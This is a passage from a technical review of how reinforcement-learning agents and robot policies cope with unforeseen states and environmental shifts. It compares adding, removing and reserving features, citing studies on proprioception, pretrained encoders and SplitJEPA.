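The researchers kept the interface but trained new agents under the changed conditions. The figures therefore show that agents could still learn something from the old features and reward, but not how a trained agent would cope with a sudden change. It is also unclear how much of each drop came from the interface. Finding out would have required searching again for a better interface under the changed conditions.

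LIMEN needs a reliable measure of success from the simulator, and its programs can read the simulator's internal state. In the grid worlds this state includes the whole map, whereas the standard agent sees only the 7 × 7 area around it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that the standard agent never receives and that a robot in the real world might not have either. Failures during the search do no harm because they happen in simulation. But a program that reads the simulator's state can't compute an ambulance feature if the simulator contains no ambulances.

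### What to do in a state nobody planned for

An agent may also enter a state that was missing from its model altogether. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that begins with a list of known states and adds new ones as it reaches them. It has no information about a new state, so it gives each action there the average value that the action has in the known states:

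Q(new state, a) = average of Q(s, a) over all known states s

The agent chooses the action with the highest average, observes the result and learns from then on as usual.

This rule does badly for the driving agent at first. Driving on was better than pulling over in every state of the simulator, so when the agent meets its first ambulance, it drives on and loses 100. It can then learn from the mistake, but the model does not prevent it.

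The theory does guarantee that such mistakes become rare. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the agent's total regret grows no faster than roughly

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

if we ignore constants and logarithms. Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per episode approaches zero. The first two terms are the bound for a comparable algorithm that knows all the states from the beginning, and the third is the added cost of having to discover them.

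Zhu and colleagues describe the bound as comparable to the best existing ones, but the added term is no larger than the first only if there are at least H × S actions. With 100 states and episodes of 10 steps, that is 1,000 actions. With 5 actions, the added term is about 14 times the first. These are upper bounds, so the actual penalty for discovering states could be much smaller, but they don't show that it is close to zero.

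The proof also needs two strong assumptions. First, new states must, with high probability, be no more valuable than the average known state. This keeps the starting values optimistic enough for the algorithm to work. Second, every action in every state must have some chance of leading to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 95% guarantee, that chance must be at least 0.41%, which limits the world to 244 states. Under this assumption, the agent probably discovers every state within the first 100 episodes. Real environments contain much rarer events, and those are often the ones a designer has missed.

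The model also assumes that the agent can recognise a new state. If an agent's features are the same for a road with an ambulance and one without, it never adds a separate state for the ambulance to its list. Growing awareness in this sense lets an agent act once its features distinguish a new state, but it does not supply those features.

### Adapting to a sudden change

Sometimes the agent has the right features but has learned the wrong consequences for its actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studies changes that an agent can discover only through experience. In one grid world, a yellow key opens the door until, without warning, only the blue key does. In another, deadly lava becomes safe to walk on, which creates a shortcut.

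An agent can easily notice a change that breaks its routine, because its reward falls, but it may never discover a change that creates an opportunity. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has no reason to test whether it has become safe, and some of the 11 exploration methods that Balloch compared never found the shortcut across it. The methods that adapted best overall added randomness or deliberately encouraged varied behaviour.

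Balloch also built WorldCloner, an agent that describes its environment with explicit rules. When an event contradicts a rule, the agent can split the rule by a variable in its state description. For example, a rule that keys open doors could become separate rules for yellow and blue keys. The agent then practises in a simulation based on the updated rules. This lets it start using a distinction it had ignored, but only if the state description already includes that distinction.

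The table compares WorldCloner with Dreamer, which learns a neural model of its environment, and PPO, which learns no such model.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Lava becomes safe | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never fully recovered |

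Explicit rules helped most with finding the shortcut but had no clear advantage over Dreamer in the other two cases. These are also small grids with tidy state descriptions, which suit a rule-based agent.

Balloch trained a neural model for robots with cameras. Its predictions pass through a layer of named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. The model identified these concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%, and retained them much better than an ordinary model when it adapted to a new task. This protects useful features from being overwritten during retraining. However, people still had to choose and label the concepts beforehand, and the agent acts on what it learned before the change until it has adapted.

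## Whether more features make an agent more robust

Adding a feature after a failure is slow, so a designer may prefer to prepare the agent in advance. One strategy is to give the agent many features, in the hope that they include whatever becomes important later. The opposite strategy is to remove features that are likely to vary between environments, so that the agent can't depend on them. Both have worked in experiments, and for some features the right choice depends on what changes between environments.

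### Removing the parts that vary

In *CROP*, Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross a small grid with deadly holes. An agent that saw the whole grid learned a safe path, but after the researchers moved the holes, it walked into the nearest one. It had trained on a single layout, where memorising a route worked as well as looking for holes.

CROP stands for compact reshaped observation processing. It replaces the full map with one of three smaller views:

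- **Radius:** the 5 × 5 area around the agent.
- **Action:** the four squares the agent could step onto next.
- **Object:** the distance and direction to the nearest square of each type, such as a hole or the goal.

With any of these views, agents avoided the moved holes and took the shortest path. The radius and object views also halved the training steps needed.

The smaller views help because a hole on the agent's right looks the same anywhere on the map. This is deliberate state aliasing, which is safe only if squares that look alike require the same action. An agent that sees just four squares has the same view throughout any open area, so it can't adjust its direction there. The four-square view was enough in this test, where only the holes moved, but it might not be if the goal moved too.

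Agents still needed a smaller view when they trained on varied mazes. Agents that saw the full map and trained on 100 random 7 × 7 mazes did well in an unseen maze at first, but their scores there fell almost to the minimum as they mastered the training mazes. The choice of view mattered more in 11 × 11 mazes, where only the radius view gave good results after training on 100 mazes.

### When a robot should know its own position

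Many robots receive *proprioception*, readings of their own joints and gripper, along with camera images. The table shows how often robots succeeded with and without proprioception.

| Situation | With | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a pen, table at its training height of 80 cm | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Same task, table at 72 cm | 0/30 | 30/30 |
| Same task, table at 90 cm | 0/30 | 17/30 |
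| Putting a block in a bowl, main camera black | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| Same task, main camera frozen | 5/10 | 0/10 |
| Grasping a thin flat sheet, in simulation | 78% | 50% |

The pen results come from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*. All the demonstrations used one table height, so the gripper's height reliably indicated when to grasp. Without that input, the policy had to use the images. A wider view from two wrist cameras then raised success at 90 cm from 17 to 29 out of 30.

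Removing proprioception worked only because the policy's actions were movements relative to the gripper's current position. When the policy output absolute positions or joint angles instead, it never succeeded at a new height, even without proprioception.

The block results show the opposite risk. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot could often work around a lost view of the scene if it had proprioception, the sense of where its own arm was. When the wrist camera went black, the robot failed with or without proprioception, because proprioception could not replace the lost view of the object. The sheet result in *META-Robot* (2026) shows that removing a feature can hurt even when no sensor fails. The sheet lies so flat that a camera can't easily show where the gripper will make contact.

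Either problem is hard to detect with ordinary tests. In Suh and colleagues' simulations with working cameras, one policy succeeded 95.3% of the time with proprioception and 94.7% without it. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of adding proprioception to the same model. Average success over 45 tasks rose by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points, but the change ranged from −1.2 to +7.0 points depending on the method and type of task.

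An extra feature can also make an agent learn less from the features it already has. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies using both vision and proprioception did 15.8% worse than policies using vision alone. Proprioception reduced the training error faster, so the network learned less from the images, much as simplicity bias would predict. Performance suffered mainly when the robot had to change its motion and locate an object.

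Sometimes a designer can keep a feature but change what it is measured against. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, studied a robot that moves along rails and stands bottles upright on shop shelves. They subtracted its starting position from every later reading:

s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀

With relative rail positions, an arm's move from 120 to 125 cm and a move from 180 to 185 cm are both recorded as 5. The policy that used these relative positions succeeded in 50% of trials at familiar positions and 25% at new ones. A policy without the rail position succeeded in 20% of trials in both cases. A policy with absolute positions succeeded in 5% of trials at familiar positions, and the researchers stopped its test at new ones because the robot moved dangerously.

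The test was small, and the researchers changed both the policies' features and how the policies expressed their actions, so the gain may not come from the feature change alone. The new encoding also leaves out how close the arm is to the end of its rail, which could matter in another task.

### Keeping features that training doesn't need

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make the case for breadth. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest average error that a linear classifier can reach on data P using the features Φ. Then Φ₁ adds something to Φ₂ only if

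C_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C_P(Φ₂)

Whether more features make an agent more robust depends on the data distribution. If every ambulance in training has both a siren and flashing lights, a network that detects sirens gains nothing by also detecting lights. If some ambulances later drive with their sirens off, the network needs to detect lights to recognize them. Zhang and Bottou therefore warn against "premature feature selection".

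Their remedy is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, join the resulting features, and fit a new linear classifier for each new task. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks that learned their features on ImageNet. The last two columns are new tasks.

| Source of features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
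| One network | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One much wider network | 375 million | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four networks trained together | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since the widest network has the most parameters but does much worse on iNaturalist than the separately trained ones. A single training run seems to discard features that add little to the training task. Common training settings can make this worse. For example, a small penalty on large weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of the same features on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

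The new classifier in these experiments learns from labelled examples of the new task, so the results show that broad features make it easier to adapt. A test on tumour images is closer to an agent that meets a shift unprepared. The networks were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another, without any labels from it. Features from 20 networks raised accuracy from 66.6% to 76.5%, and the results varied much less between runs.

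Having a feature doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. If sirens and lights always occur together in training, the data don't determine how much weight each should get, just as with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. An agent that puts nearly all the weight on the siren will drive on when it meets a silent ambulance, even though it detects the lights.

### Large pretrained encoders in control tasks

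Developers now often get a broad set of features by using an image encoder already trained on a large, varied collection of images. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) found that such encoders did much better than networks trained from scratch when the scene changed severely. Partly retraining the encoder gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes.

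Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested nine encoders. They measured how well simple predictors could use each encoder's features to recover a simulator's full state, including object positions, materials and lighting. This score had an average correlation of 0.753 with the success of robot policies, which supports using broader features. But no encoder was best in every environment. CLIP and DINOv2, two of the most widely used, did poorly in a simulator with cartoon-like images when the researchers kept them frozen.

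More detailed features do not always make an agent more robust. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), robot policies learned to predict the features of a future image, using one of six encoders. Across seven kinds of shift, the average success rate ranged from 76.2% with the best encoder to 60.0% with the worst, which was the one designed to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the image. The ranking also varied by shift, with DINOv2 ahead under sensor noise and another encoder ahead under new lighting.

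Pretraining reduces the harm from a shift but doesn't eliminate it. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), every encoder tested on a real robot succeeded less often when researchers changed the lighting or added a red book and a toy tower to the scene.

A designer can also combine the two strategies by starting with broad features and then discarding what doesn't matter for control. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) does this with a form of bisimulation, producing a representation with a tenth as many dimensions as that of a comparable system. Under visual shifts, it lost no performance on average when built on DINOv2, but lost 29.4% when its encoder was trained from scratch. The compression appears to work best when it starts from a good set of features.

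### SplitJEPA's stable and variable blocks

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) separates features instead of deleting them. Its network learns to predict its own future features and divides them into a stable block and a variable one. To learn the difference, it trains on pairs of images that share task content, such as one scene from two cameras, with a penalty when the stable block differs within a pair.

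The pairs must vary in enough ways. If the light gets one unit brighter every time the camera moves one unit to the right, brightness minus camera position never changes, so the network can't distinguish that difference from something stable. The paper proves that the method recovers the two blocks if the pairs cover every direction of variation and certain assumptions about how the world changes over time hold.

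The researchers then trained robot policies on the stable block alone or on both. The table shows how often, in percent, the robot brought a cube within 10 cm of its goal, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Task and shift | Stable block | Both blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push, no shift | 99.3 ± 0.6 | 99.3 ± 0.6 |
| Push, camera turned 10° | 71.5 ± 10.4 | 75.3 ± 8.1 |
| Push, lighting dimmed to 60% | 99.7 ± 0.6 | 98.3 ± 1.5 |
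| Push, camera and lighting | 64.5 ± 12.7 | 70.2 ± 12.9 |
| Pick up, no shift | 45.0 ± 2.4 | 46.3 ± 4.9 |
| Pick up, camera turned 10° | 30.3 ± 6.1 | 27.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pick up, lighting dimmed to 60% | 42.7 ± 4.5 | 43.3 ± 2.9 |
| Pick up, camera and lighting | 28.3 ± 3.9 | 30.3 ± 1.7 |

The stable block alone did better than both blocks together at pushing in dim light and at picking up with a turned camera, but worse under the other four shifts. These differences are all small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that either choice is better.

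Training the stable block to agree within pairs mattered far more. Without that step, success at pushing under the combined shift fell from 64.5% to 15.7% with the stable block alone, and from 70.2% to 6.5% with both blocks. Success without a shift stayed at about 98%.

The researchers also corrupted the variable block directly. With strong noise, policies that used both blocks kept only 44.1% of their normal success at pushing and 29.6% at picking up. Policies that used only the stable block were unaffected because they never received the corrupted numbers. The drop shows that a policy will come to rely on the variable block if it has access to it.

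### Weighing shortcuts against blind spots

Each added feature gives the agent another possible shortcut to learn. Suppose an agent learns a yes-or-no decision from 10 demonstrations and has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features that vary at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every decision, so about one of them will. More data quickly eliminates these accidental matches. With 20 demonstrations, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

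More data of the same kind doesn't help when the match is built into the training environment, as it was with the 80 cm table. Even varied data may not be enough. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues collected demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy with proprioception succeeded in 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm.

Each removed feature is a possible blind spot, and its cost depends on how often the missing information will matter. Suppose a robot meets a new table height on a share *a* of its jobs and a blacked-out main camera on a share *b*. Using the success rates from the proprioception table, and averaging the two new heights, removing proprioception gains 0.78*a* and loses 0.90*b*. Removal is better if

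0.78a > 0.90b

or when new heights are more than about 1.15 times as common as blackouts. The figures come from different robots, so the exact threshold is only illustrative. But neither event appears in the training data, so the designer has to estimate *a* and *b* from knowledge of where the robot will work. If one failure is more harmful than the other, the designer must weight it accordingly.

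To remove a feature safely, a designer has to know that the remaining features will still determine the best action after the shift. Knowing that the feature will vary isn't enough. The presence of ambulances varies from drive to drive, which is why the car needs to detect them. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about camera position, which is irrelevant to recognising an object but essential for working out where the camera is.

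If an agent has more features, its designer has less need to predict which one will matter in a new environment. But the designer then needs either training data in which the likely shortcuts fail or a way for the agent to learn from feedback after the environment changes.

### Keeping a feature in reserve

An agent could also store a feature without letting its policy use it. This prevents the feature from becoming a shortcut, and if it later proves important, the agent only has to learn what to do with it. But until then, the agent acts as if the feature were missing, so a driving agent with an unused ambulance feature will still fail to pull over for the first ambulance.

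The reserve also has to stay outside the policy's normal training. Otherwise the policy may come to depend on it, as one did on SplitJEPA's variable block, or training may discard it, as Zhang and Bottou found. Lu and colleagues compromise by reducing how much the network learns from proprioception when the robot is likely to be changing its motion. Their policies beat vision-only policies, but the method requires knowing when each kind of information should matter.

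The agent also needs a signal for when to start using the feature. A novelty detector could monitor the feature, but it would also react to harmless novelties. Human feedback is more specific, though it may come only after a mistake. The delivery robot described earlier avoided such mistakes by asking permission first, which was possible only because its designers already knew where the dangerous decisions would be.
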